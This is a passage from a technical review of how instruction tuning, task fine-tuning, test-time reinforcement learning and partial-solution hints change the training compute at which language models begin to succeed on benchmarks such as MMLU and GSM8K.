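If a shortage of sequential steps limits direct answering, looping addresses the cause, because it gives the model more steps without requiring it to write out any reasoning. But a looped model that answers immediately may have done more sequential work than an older model did in a short chain of thought, so direct answering is no longer the same baseline for g(x) from one generation of models to the next.

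## Does instruction tuning lower the threshold?

Instruction tuning can greatly lower the threshold when a model gets only an instruction. In one model family, it cut the training compute needed by a factor of more than 100. The gain is much smaller relative to an untuned model that gets a few solved examples, and on some tasks there is none.

### How the tuning works

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned Google's LaMDA models and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates per dataset that turn each item into a request, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They trained the model to produce the answers, then tested it on a cluster they had left out of the tuning.

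The tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 0.25 billion tokens. For the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, that is 6 × 6.8 × 10^10 × 2.5 × 10^8, or about 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of its original training compute. So little training is unlikely to teach a model much about the world, but it could bring out abilities the model already has. An untuned model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, since web pages often list several in a row. Tuning makes an answer more likely than another question.

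### FLAN and T0

FLAN's instruction tuning made the LaMDA models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse at unseen tasks, but made the two largest models much better. According to a 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues, the tuning hurt models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less and first helped at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), published a month after FLAN, reported that instruction tuning helped smaller models. Its main model, T0, is a tuned version of T5, a Google model with separate networks for reading the input (the encoder) and writing the output (the decoder). T0 has 11 billion parameters and matched or beat the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets when neither model was given examples. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved with tuning.

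This result contradicts FLAN when models are compared by parameter count, but barely does when they are compared by training FLOP. Each token passes through only one half of an encoder-decoder model, so T5 needs about half the usual compute per parameter. The survey lists 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the 11-billion-parameter T5, which puts it between LaMDA 8B and 68B. The 3-billion-parameter version, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, used about 10^22 FLOP, just above LaMDA 8B.

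A year later, *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff et al., 2022) provided the real contradiction by finding that tuning helped even the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models without a separate encoder.

| Model | Architecture | Training compute (FLOP) | Tuning tokens | Effect on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | decoder only | 1.2 × 10^21 | 13 billion | better |
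| LaMDA 8B | decoder only | 7 × 10^21 | 0.25 billion | worse |
| T5 3B | encoder-decoder | 1.0 × 10^22 | about 13 billion | better |
| T5 11B | encoder-decoder | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 13 billion | better |
| LaMDA 68B | decoder only | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.25 billion | better |

BLOOM also had the largest shift in threshold. Without tuning or examples, even the 176-billion-parameter version, trained with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, scored near chance on the unseen tasks. Tuning therefore improved scores at one three-hundredth of the compute at which untuned models were still near chance. The gap between tuned and untuned models grew with size, but as with few-shot examples, a growing gap in points is weak evidence about the steepness of the curves.

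### Why did tuning hurt the small LaMDA models?

Wei and colleagues guessed that learning about 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity. The best evidence against this comes from tuning on many more tasks. Chung and colleagues (2022) tuned T5 and PaLM on Flan 2022, a collection of 1,836 tasks, and Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested the parts of that method separately in *The Flan Collection*. They tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,873 tasks. Accuracy on MMLU, which was not among the tuning tasks, kept rising with the number of tasks at every size except the smallest. Accuracy on the tuning tasks themselves peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, so capacity does matter for those. But if a T5 model with far fewer than 8 billion parameters can be tuned on over a thousand tasks and still improve on new ones, 40 tasks should not use up the capacity of LaMDA 8B.

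Sanh and colleagues suggested two other causes, architecture and the variety of their prompts. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested the first in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They trained several kinds of model on the same 168 billion tokens and tuned them all on T0's data. Decoder-only models trained to predict the next token did best before tuning, but the best model after tuning was an encoder-decoder trained to fill in missing stretches of text, as Google trained T5. Architecture and training objective therefore affect how well a tuned model does, but the BLOOM result shows that a small decoder-only model can also benefit from tuning.

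Prompt variety looks like a weaker explanation. T0 improved substantially over the untuned T5 even with one prompt per dataset, and more prompts added to the gain. FLAN's own data also work in a small model. After Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on them, it scored 41.4% on MMLU without examples in the prompt, compared with 25% for guessing.

Two more differences seem important, and none of these papers isolated them. One is the amount of tuning. Wang and colleagues followed T0's procedure and tuned on 13 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as FLAN. A short run might disrupt a small model's existing behavior before the model has learned to follow instructions.

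The studies also differ in their baselines. Sanh and colleagues gave T5 the same instructions before and after tuning. Wei and colleagues gave untuned LaMDA the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, because the untuned model was not suited to instructions. Those prompts phrase a task as text to continue, and Wang and colleagues found that they raise scores most for untuned decoder-only models. On T0's tests, by contrast, Wang and colleagues' untuned models scored 41.7% to 42.4%, where chance is 41.7%. Tuning can hardly lower a score that is already at chance, but untuned LaMDA 8B may have scored several points above chance. This difference could explain much of the conflict between the studies, though testing that would require running the small LaMDA models with both sets of prompts.

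### Adding chain of thought to the tuning data

Flan 2022 also includes examples with written reasoning. Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 with and without them. These are its scores in percent on BIG-Bench Hard:

| Tuning data | Direct, no examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Direct, with examples | Chain of thought, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 26.2 | 33.9 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
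| Without reasoning | 18.2 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 12.0 |

Without reasoning in the tuning data, chain of thought scores the same as direct answering when the prompt has no examples and 18 points lower when it has some. With reasoning in the data, it scores about 8 points higher without examples and only 4 points lower with them. The model was trained with about 10^22 FLOP, at the bottom of the range where chain of thought began to help in 2022. So whether chain of thought beats direct answering in a model this size depends on the tuning data as well as on the prompt.

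### Three effects that look alike

Tuning can lower a threshold by helping the model understand the request, by getting it to answer in the expected form, or by teaching it the task. For questions with open answers, a rough formula is

accuracy = u × v × a

where u is the share of requests that the model interprets correctly, v is the share of answers that the scoring program can read, and a is the accuracy when neither goes wrong. With u = 0.3, v = 0.4 and a = 0.5, the score is 6%. If tuning raises u and v to 0.9, the score becomes 40%, though the model is no better at the task itself. (The formula treats the three as independent, which they probably aren't.)

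BLOOM is a clear example of the first effect. On XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, the tuned 176-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% with instructions in English. When Muennighoff and colleagues had people translate the instructions into the language of the questions, it scored 40.4% on the same questions, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The tuning prompts had all been in English. Adding machine-translated ones raised the score with translated instructions to 43.9% but lowered the score with English instructions to 49.0%.

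To separate the effects, one could score models of many sizes under the five conditions below and fit a curve to each.

| Model | Prompt and scoring | What a gain over the previous row suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Instruction only; score the written answer | – |
| Untuned | Instruction only; compare the probabilities of the listed options | The model had trouble with the form of the answer |
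| Untuned | Add solved examples; compare probabilities | It had trouble understanding the request |
| Tuned without any tasks of the tested type | Instruction only; compare probabilities | Tuning taught something general that examples do not convey |
| Tuned with related tasks included | Instruction only; compare probabilities | It learned the task from the tuning data |

The separation is imperfect because a model can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did with rotated letters. Comparing probabilities works only with a fixed list of options.

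Wei and colleagues' results cover part of this test, at one size. The table gives scores for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA.

| Task | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French to English (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
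| ANLI, first round | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| ANLI, second round | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |

On the first three tasks, ten examples or fewer raise scores as much as tuning does. The model could evidently already judge reviews, recall facts and translate, but did these tasks poorly without examples. Anyone who plotted only the scores without examples would wrongly conclude that tuning had lowered the threshold for these abilities.

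On ANLI, by contrast, examples don't help, but tuning adds 4 to 8 points, even though the tuning data contained no natural language inference tasks and no tasks of a similar type, paraphrase. The model may have learned something from related tasks such as reading comprehension, or the examples may have been a poor way to explain the task.

To check whether the instructions matter, the team also tuned LaMDA on the same tasks without them. Labelling each item with only the names of its task and dataset gave an average score of 47.0 over four types of unseen task, compared with 55.2 for full instructions. Removing the names as well gave 37.3, but that figure exaggerates the difference, because the model was then given instructions for the first time during the test.

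A wider comparison supports the idea that tuning mostly reveals existing ability. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tuned 90 models based on Llama-2 and Mistral. The tuned models' scores without examples correlated with the untuned models' scores with examples. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the tuned models solved nothing that the untuned ones could not solve with examples. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' earlier conclusion that tuning adds no real reasoning. But six tasks and models of up to 13 billion parameters are limited evidence for a claim about limits, and a rank correlation would not reveal a gain that raised all the scores equally.

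One experiment tested whether a model could understand a request separately from whether it could do the task. Researchers tuned a model to write its own solved examples before answering, then gave those examples to the untuned model. The results indicated that the tuned model could write suitable examples even for new tasks, so it could identify what was being asked whether or not it could do the task.

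They also looked for the third effect by tuning Llama-2 13B on four mixtures, ranging from one that included the tested task to one with only text-generation tasks. Accuracy rose as the tuning tasks became more similar to the tested task, but with only two test tasks, the trend was not statistically significant.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

Even an untuned model has had some practice at following instructions, although all these comparisons assume it has had none. Sanh and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the web has many pages of trivia questions with their answers, which act as training data for question answering. Some developers soon added such data on purpose by mixing collections of tasks into the main training run. Longpre and colleagues list two early examples, ExT5 and GLM-130B.

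By 2025 some small models had taken the practice much further. MobileLLM-R1's main training included the training sets of common benchmarks, and Baguettotron was trained on synthetic text built around questions and worked answers. The performance curve for such models before instruction tuning already includes much of the gain that FLAN's tuning was meant to add.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) shows how much untuned models now differ. Each model had 20 attempts at each of 500 competition-style math problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Tuning raised the share solved by a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%, and by a SmolLM model of the same size from 72.0% to 86.2%, so the untuned SmolLM beat the tuned Llama. Differences in training text are a likely reason, so a threshold for "untuned models" means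 little unless we know what they were trained on.

The Llama gain is also hard to explain by better formatting alone. A model that gives a readable answer only 40% of the time would almost certainly give at least one readable answer in 20 attempts, unless it failed in the same way every time. Tuning probably taught this model some mathematics, since tuning today often includes far more than FLAN's short run, such as reinforcement learning.

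In FLAN, the gain from instruction tuning grew with model size. In the 2026 results, the gain on the competition-style problems shrinks as models grow, and above 70 billion parameters untuned models do about as well as tuned ones. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples, the untuned Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of problems and the tuned one 91.5%. The gain shrinks partly because large models have little room left to improve on these tests. Allowing twenty attempts also hides gains in reliability, which matter to someone who asks only once.

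### Small tuned models, and tasks where tuning hurts

Tuning still makes models worse at some tasks, and greater scale does not always fix this. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared tuned and untuned programming models question by question. The differences faded as the DeepSeek-Coder models grew, but stayed significant at most sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. In both families, the untuned models were better at filling in missing code. That task is close to the models' original training, so instructions add little. FLAN had a similar weakness, beating untuned LaMDA on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to continuing a text.

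*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models know real-world statistics, using 94 of its harder tasks. Instruction tuning raised the score from zero to above zero on some of them and, less often, lowered the score.

For models of about a billion parameters, MobileLLM-R1 comes closest to showing a new crossover. Its final training raised the GSM8K score only at 950 million parameters (2.4 × 10^22 FLOP), which is within FLAN's earlier range. That amount of compute is not a general minimum, since the tuned Falcon-H1-Tiny answers about a fifth of GSM8K problems correctly with far less.

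*CLASS-IT* (2025) tested instruction tuning at the smallest scale, on BabyLM models, which are trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then fine-tuned on a specific task, but the gain was less apparent when they were tested without this step.

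## What happens to the threshold when every model is fine-tuned on the task?

When researchers trained a large set of models on examples of the tested task, the threshold fell by a factor of 23 on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. The tuning seems mostly to have brought out knowledge the models already had on MMLU, but on GSM8K it probably taught them some mathematics too.

### Moving the elbow with more data

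Snell and colleagues tested the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama models. They took copies saved at many points during training and tested them first with a few solved examples in the prompt, then after fine-tuning on the task. The tasks were GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. On GSM8K, both the prompts and the fine-tuning data included written reasoning, so any gain from fine-tuning came on top of the gain from chain of thought.

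The horizontal axis is pretraining loss in nats, where lower is better. On GSM8K and MMLU, the fine-tuned models followed the same kind of bent line as the prompted ones, but the bend came at a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task. The bend shifted by the same amount for all three model sizes. When the team fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter versions on random subsets of the data, larger subsets shifted it further. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the full training set shifted the bend to a higher loss than that of even the weakest version tested.

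The team also tried gentler methods on MMLU. Neither going from zero to five examples in the prompt nor prefix tuning meaningfully moved the elbow. Prefix tuning leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a short sequence of vectors that the model reads before the prompt. It raised the scores of models already past the elbow, which made the curve steeper. Even a slight change to the parameters, however, moved the elbow. Rank-1 LoRA, which restricts the change to each weight matrix to the product of one column and one row of numbers, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did.

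### Predicting the threshold for prompted models

Snell and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting method. If tuning on less and less data moves the elbow back towards stronger models, one can extend the trend to almost no data and estimate where the elbow will be for models that only get a prompt. Their formula for the elbow after tuning on D examples is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted to the data. Since log 1 = 0, C is the elbow for a single example. With invented values of k = 0.001, α = 3 and C = 1.9, and natural logarithms, the elbow is at 1.90 nats for 5 examples, 1.96 for 50, 2.14 for 500 and 2.52 for 5,000.

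For the prompted case, the team sets D to the number of solved examples in the prompt. Reading examples in a prompt differs from training on them, but the formula's output changes so little when D is small that values up to about ten times larger gave similar forecasts.

The elbow then goes into a bent line for accuracy at loss L:

accuracy = A × max(0, E(D) − L) + B + Δ

B is the floor and A is the slope. Δ applies only to fine-tuned models and accounts for superficial gains. For example, always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6% on the test set.

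The team made every fit on the 3-billion-parameter versions, which still scored at or near the floor when prompted, and used the larger models to find the true elbow. The last column of the table shows how far ahead the method still worked when the team left out the strongest of the small versions. It compares the compute of the first model past the elbow with that of the strongest model used in the fit.

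| Task | Predicted elbow (nats) | True elbow (nats) | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, which is fairly lenient. In the Llama 2 family, loss fell by 0.075 nats between 34 and 70 billion parameters, or about 0.24 nats per order of magnitude of compute. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in compute. On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, guessing that the rise would begin right after the last tested model might also have passed. The MMLU and GSM8K results are more impressive, although a GSM8K forecast made slightly less far ahead narrowly failed.

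The fits can also be fragile. The team drew two random subsets of each size, and using only one subset per size raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to almost 1.6 nats.

They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, that nobody can check yet. All the Llama 2 models scored under 0.2% on APPS when prompted. The method predicted an elbow at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Training a 325-billion-parameter model on Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens would take 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the compute of the largest Llama 2.

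### Tuning 56 models on the same data

The OpenLLaMA elbows are measured in nats and come from one model family. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured thresholds in FLOP across many families. They fine-tuned each of their 56 base models on the same task data for three passes. The data were questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 worked math problems with 200 million tokens for GSM8K.

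To see how the threshold moved, they tested the models trained before November 2023 at several points during fine-tuning. At each point they fitted a bent line to find the threshold, and also a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the straight line explains.

| Task examples seen | MMLU threshold (FLOP) | MMLU R² | GSM8K threshold (FLOP) | GSM8K R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
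| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.52 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 | 9.1 × 10^21 | 0.67 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.78 |
| 320,000 | – | – | 1.3 × 10^21 | 0.86 |

The MMLU threshold fell by 1.4 orders of magnitude, from about the training compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. Pythia is a family of open models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. At an average of 300 tokens each, the 64,000 examples contain about 19 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Pythia's original training text.

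Only two of the models, Pythia 70M and 160M, used less training compute than the lowest MMLU threshold, so the fit cannot locate that threshold precisely.

### What the straighter line shows about steepness

The R² of 0.95 could mean that tuning made the rise gentler, or only that it shifted the curve to the left. Before tuning, a straight line has to fit a long flat stretch followed by a climb. If the climb instead starts at the left edge of the data, almost every model is on it, so a straight line fits better even if the climb is just as steep.

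The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose the models are evenly spread on the logarithmic compute axis and lie exactly on a bent line. Let q be the share of the axis to the right of the elbow. The best straight line then has

R² = 12q × (1/4 − q/6)² / (1/3 − q/4)

The slope of the bent line cancels out of R². The older models range from about 1.3 × 10^20 to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the measured MMLU thresholds give q = 0.47 before tuning and 0.83 after it. Moving the threshold is enough to raise R² from 0.77 to 0.99. The measured R² values are lower because real scores are noisy, but they increase by a similar amount. The increase is therefore evidence of an earlier threshold but almost no evidence about steepness.

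On MMLU, tuning seems to spread the rise in scores over a wider range of training compute, since it helps models near the untuned threshold a lot and the largest ones very little. In the plots by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the best older models score close to 70% with or without tuning. Untuned models therefore gain about 45 points between their threshold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and Llama-2 70B at 8.4 × 10^23, or roughly 25 points per order of magnitude. Tuned models gain the same amount starting from 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 14 points per order of magnitude.

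Snell and colleagues' formula does not allow for this, because it uses a single slope A for every amount of data and so assumes that tuning shifts the curve in parallel. Their plots show the same bent shape before and after tuning, but the accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the slopes are equal. The prompted models in the fit were on or near the floor, so nearly all the information about the slope came from the tuned models. The team then checked where the prompted elbow fell, but not how steeply the curve rose beyond it.

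The two results disagree more when performance is plotted against compute instead of loss. Loss falls more slowly as compute grows. In the Llama 2 family, it falls by 0.28 nats per order of magnitude of compute between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and by 0.24 between 34 and 70 billion. A curve that shifts in parallel towards higher loss should therefore look slightly steeper when plotted against compute, but the MMLU curve became much shallower. Both results could be right if the shift is roughly parallel near the elbow and shrinks further up the curve. The largest OpenLLaMA model has 13 billion parameters, so that family would not show what happens near the top of the rise.

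### Does tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

A threshold measured after fine-tuning may not apply to the model as it was before. If the tuning data taught the task, the result would show how easily models of a given size can learn it, not what they could do before tuning. Snell and colleagues leave open whether tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused, and Berti and colleagues also call this unclear.

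For MMLU, the source of the tuning data matters. Snell and colleagues had no proper training set, so they tuned on MMLU's test questions and evaluated on its validation questions. Both sets cover the same 57 subjects, so the models could have learned some relevant facts during tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this by tuning on other benchmarks, whose questions are largely reading comprehension. A model can learn from these to choose among lettered options, but it can hardly learn enough law or medicine to pass an exam. Cloze scoring had already shown that the models' knowledge grows smoothly from much smaller scales.

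The amount of information in the answers also suggests that fine-tuning reveals abilities the models already have. The right letter for a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so 64,000 answers carry at most 128,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. That is enough to learn a format but not 57 subjects. The questions contain more information, but it is mostly about the passages they come with. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines teaching and elicitation using a related idea, description length (the amount of information needed to encode something).

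MMLU Pro is a harder benchmark with ten options per question, while the tuning data mostly had four. After tuning, newer models still led older ones on it by 2.4 points, a statistically significant gap. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, the gap after tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Tuning had apparently taught the models, in part, to answer with A, B, C or D.

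For GSM8K, unlike MMLU, both teams tuned on worked solutions to math problems, which show a model how to solve the kind of problem in the test as well as how to present the answer. On MMLU, the first 16,000 examples cut the threshold by a factor of 12, and the next 48,000 only halved it. On GSM8K, the first 16,000 cut it by a factor of 2.4, the next 48,000 by 2.2, and the next 256,000 by another 3.2. The gains on GSM8K had not leveled off after 320,000 examples, although one would expect them to once a model has learned what the test requires. This comparison is only suggestive, because there were few smaller models left for the MMLU threshold to move to, and the learning rate changed during each run.

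The rank-1 result is some evidence that fine-tuning reveals existing abilities, since such a small change leaves little room to store new knowledge. A rank-1 change to a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 8,000 adjustable values instead of 16 million. But a model has hundreds of matrices, so the total can still exceed a million. The team also ran this test only on MMLU. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites further evidence, a 2024 finding that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits, which are groups of connected components that do a particular job.

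### Tuning with almost no answers

A more direct test is to tune a model without showing it how to do the task. Wang and Heckel (2026) come close to this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They first train the model by reinforcement learning on one labelled example, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. Then they train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and they reward the responses that give the most common answer.

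They applied this to base models and to versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fine-tuned versions had led the base model by 27 points on average in published results. After the new procedure, the gap nearly vanished. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model shows the pattern in numbers:

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, after the procedure | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after the procedure |
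|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned for reasoning | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |

One labelled problem cannot teach a model enough mathematics to raise its score from 0.6% to 40.5%, so the published score greatly understated what the base model could do. The results slightly exaggerate how much the gap between the base and fine-tuned models shrank. The fine-tuned model scored lower after the procedure than in its published result, which suggests that the two sets of tests used different settings.

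Wang and Heckel trained on the test questions without their answers, which could have inflated the scores. As a check, they trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same.

Rewarding agreement still makes a model more reliable, because it trains the model to give in a single attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by majority vote. But it cannot correct a model whose usual answer is wrong. In one experiment on diagnosing patients from their records, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with the voting stage alone, without the labelled example. It learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, and its accuracy was 25%.

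DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, however, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, stayed ahead of their base models after both had gone through the procedure. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model new abilities as well as reveal ones it already has, and training on worked solutions from a stronger model is a likely way to do it. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning also taught the models something in the GSM8K experiments, though Wang and Heckel did not measure thresholds.

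Their results also show that a fine-tuned model's score depends on the tuning data. When they fine-tuned one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its MATH500 accuracy varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. With their own method, changing the labelled example changed accuracy by less than one point. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could therefore have found different thresholds with different tuning data, at least on mathematics.

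### Have newer models already had this training?

One reply to the objection is that recent base models have already seen task data in pretraining, so their thresholds reflect training on the task even without fine-tuning. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 led older models by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, and fine-tuning all the models on the task removed both leads.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then deliberately reproduced the gap by tuning copies of the older models. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Tuning both the copies and the originals further removed nearly all of that lead. The team also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and score. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 74%, but only 53% when the older models had trained on 64,000 task examples, close to the 50%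 expected from guessing.

Developers have since found more deliberate ways to make pretraining data resemble the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scored documents by similarity to benchmark examples and by default kept the top-scoring 10% of the text.

This reply is convincing about comparisons between models, but the disappearance of the gap doesn't show whether tuning reveals an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. If newer models learned some mathematics from task data during pretraining and older ones learned the same mathematics during tuning, their scores would also become equal.

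The comparison also assumes that the tuning was long enough for any earlier practice to stop mattering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take the equal scores as some evidence that it was. The assumption does not hold everywhere. On the hardest level of MATH, the newer models' lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points and remained significant. The team attributes this to those problems using much more mathematical notation than the tuning data did.

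Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They use the score after tuning to measure a model's potential, or what it can achieve once adapted, and the score before tuning to measure how ready it is for use. Likewise, a threshold measured after tuning is the training compute at which a model can do the task given a certain amount of fine-tuning, so reports of the threshold need to specify the tuning data.

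## What does the curve do when the amount of help is varied in small steps?

Showing models more of a worked solution moves their scaling curve to lower training compute and keeps its slope roughly the same. Snell and colleagues had varied help by changing the number of tuning examples, while van Adrichem and colleagues left the models unchanged and varied the help at test time. Their curves shift almost in parallel, but the match is worst near the floor, where thresholds lie.

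### Three kinds of hint

The hint level H measures the amount of help. At H = 0 the model takes the ordinary test.

Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the prompt includes the first 30% and the model has to continue from there.

Masking replaces a random share of the solution's words with a placeholder. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words, scattered through the text.

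Logit mixing brings in a stronger model, the teacher, while the tested model is writing. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The team added the two models' scores:

combined score = model's score + H × teacher's score

In an invented example, suppose the next token should be "3". The tested model gives "3" a score of 2 and "4" a score of 3, while the teacher gives them 5 and 1. At H = 0, "4" has the higher score. At H = 0.25 the two tokens tie at 3.25, and at H = 1 the correct token leads by 7 to 4. H can go above 1 here, and as it grows, every tested model eventually writes what the teacher would have written. For the Delphi models, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full solution in its prompt.

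The Delphi family has twelve levels of training compute, with models of 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Every compute level except the highest has three models that differ only in their random seed. The team tested them on 256 GSM8K problems, with five solved examples in the prompt, and each model answered each problem 32 times at each hint level. They also tested four released families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3) on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test in many fields. They tested all of these released families except Qwen3.5 on 60 AIME problems as well. For the released families, the horizontal axis is the number of parameters instead of compute.

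### What half a solution is worth

Without hints, the Delphi models stay at floor accuracy up to 10^22 FLOP and reach 7% between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. With half of the solution's words visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scores above 7%. Showing half the words therefore reduces the training compute needed to reach 7% by at least a factor of 1,000.

Part of this gain may come from models copying the answer. When masking GSM8K solutions, the team removed only the line that states the final answer, but the last calculation usually gives the same number. At H = 0.5, the answer would then be visible about half the time. When truncating solutions, the team blanked out every occurrence of the answer, and no Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP scored above 12%, even when given the rest of the solution.

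Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level for every model. The rise is steady under masking, but under truncation accuracy barely changes until most of the solution is visible. At a given hint level, larger models in a family are generally more accurate than smaller ones.

### A law that trades hints for compute

The team fitted a single formula to all models in a family and all hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β1·C + β2·H + β3))

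Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve, and F is the floor. The formula takes the larger of F and the S-curve, so accuracy stays at F until the S-curve rises above it. That point is a definite emergence point, which an ordinary logistic curve lacks.

The position on the S-curve depends only on the sum inside the brackets. β1 is the slope k from the earlier logistic formula, β2 is the amount that a full unit of H adds to the sum, and β3 sets where the curve sits. Raising H by some amount ΔH adds β2 × ΔH. Extra training compute has the same effect if

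β1 × ΔC = β2 × ΔH, so ΔC = (β2/β1) × ΔH

One unit of hint is therefore always worth β2/β1 orders of magnitude of compute, however large the model and however high its accuracy. Suppose that β1 = 2, β2 = 4, the unhinted midpoint is 10^24 FLOP, the floor is 2%, and the S-curve runs from 0 to 100%. One unit of H is then worth two orders of magnitude:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H = 0 | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
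|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| 10^22 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10^23 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 10^24 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Each column contains the same values as the one to its left, shifted up one row. The emergence point shifts with the rest of the curve, from 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP without a hint to 1.1 × 10^21 at H = 0.5 and 1.1 × 10^20 at H = 1. The width of the S-curve is 4.4/β1, or 2.2 orders of magnitude, in every column.

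So this law can describe only parallel shifts. The law would need another term for hints to change the slope, such as β4 × C × H, which would make the slope β1 + β4 × H.

### How parallel are the real curves?

To check the law, the team also fitted each curve separately, which takes 42 to 102 parameters per family instead of six. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Type of hint | One joint law | Separate curves |
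|---|---|---|
| Masking | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Truncation | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Logit mixing (Delphi only) | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The joint law adds no error for logit mixing and 1.3 to 1.7 points for the other two hints, which is a small increase given how many fewer parameters it uses.

But an average error of 3 points is compatible with a moderate change in slope. Two logistic curves with the same midpoint and slopes of 2 and 2.5 differ by about 3 points on average over the four orders of magnitude around that midpoint. With slopes of 1 and 2, they differ by about 11 points. So the fits make it unlikely that hints double the slope, as chain of thought did on GSM8K, but hints could still make a curve a quarter steeper or shallower. The Delphi curve without hints is especially uncertain because nearly all of its visible rise comes between the last two models.

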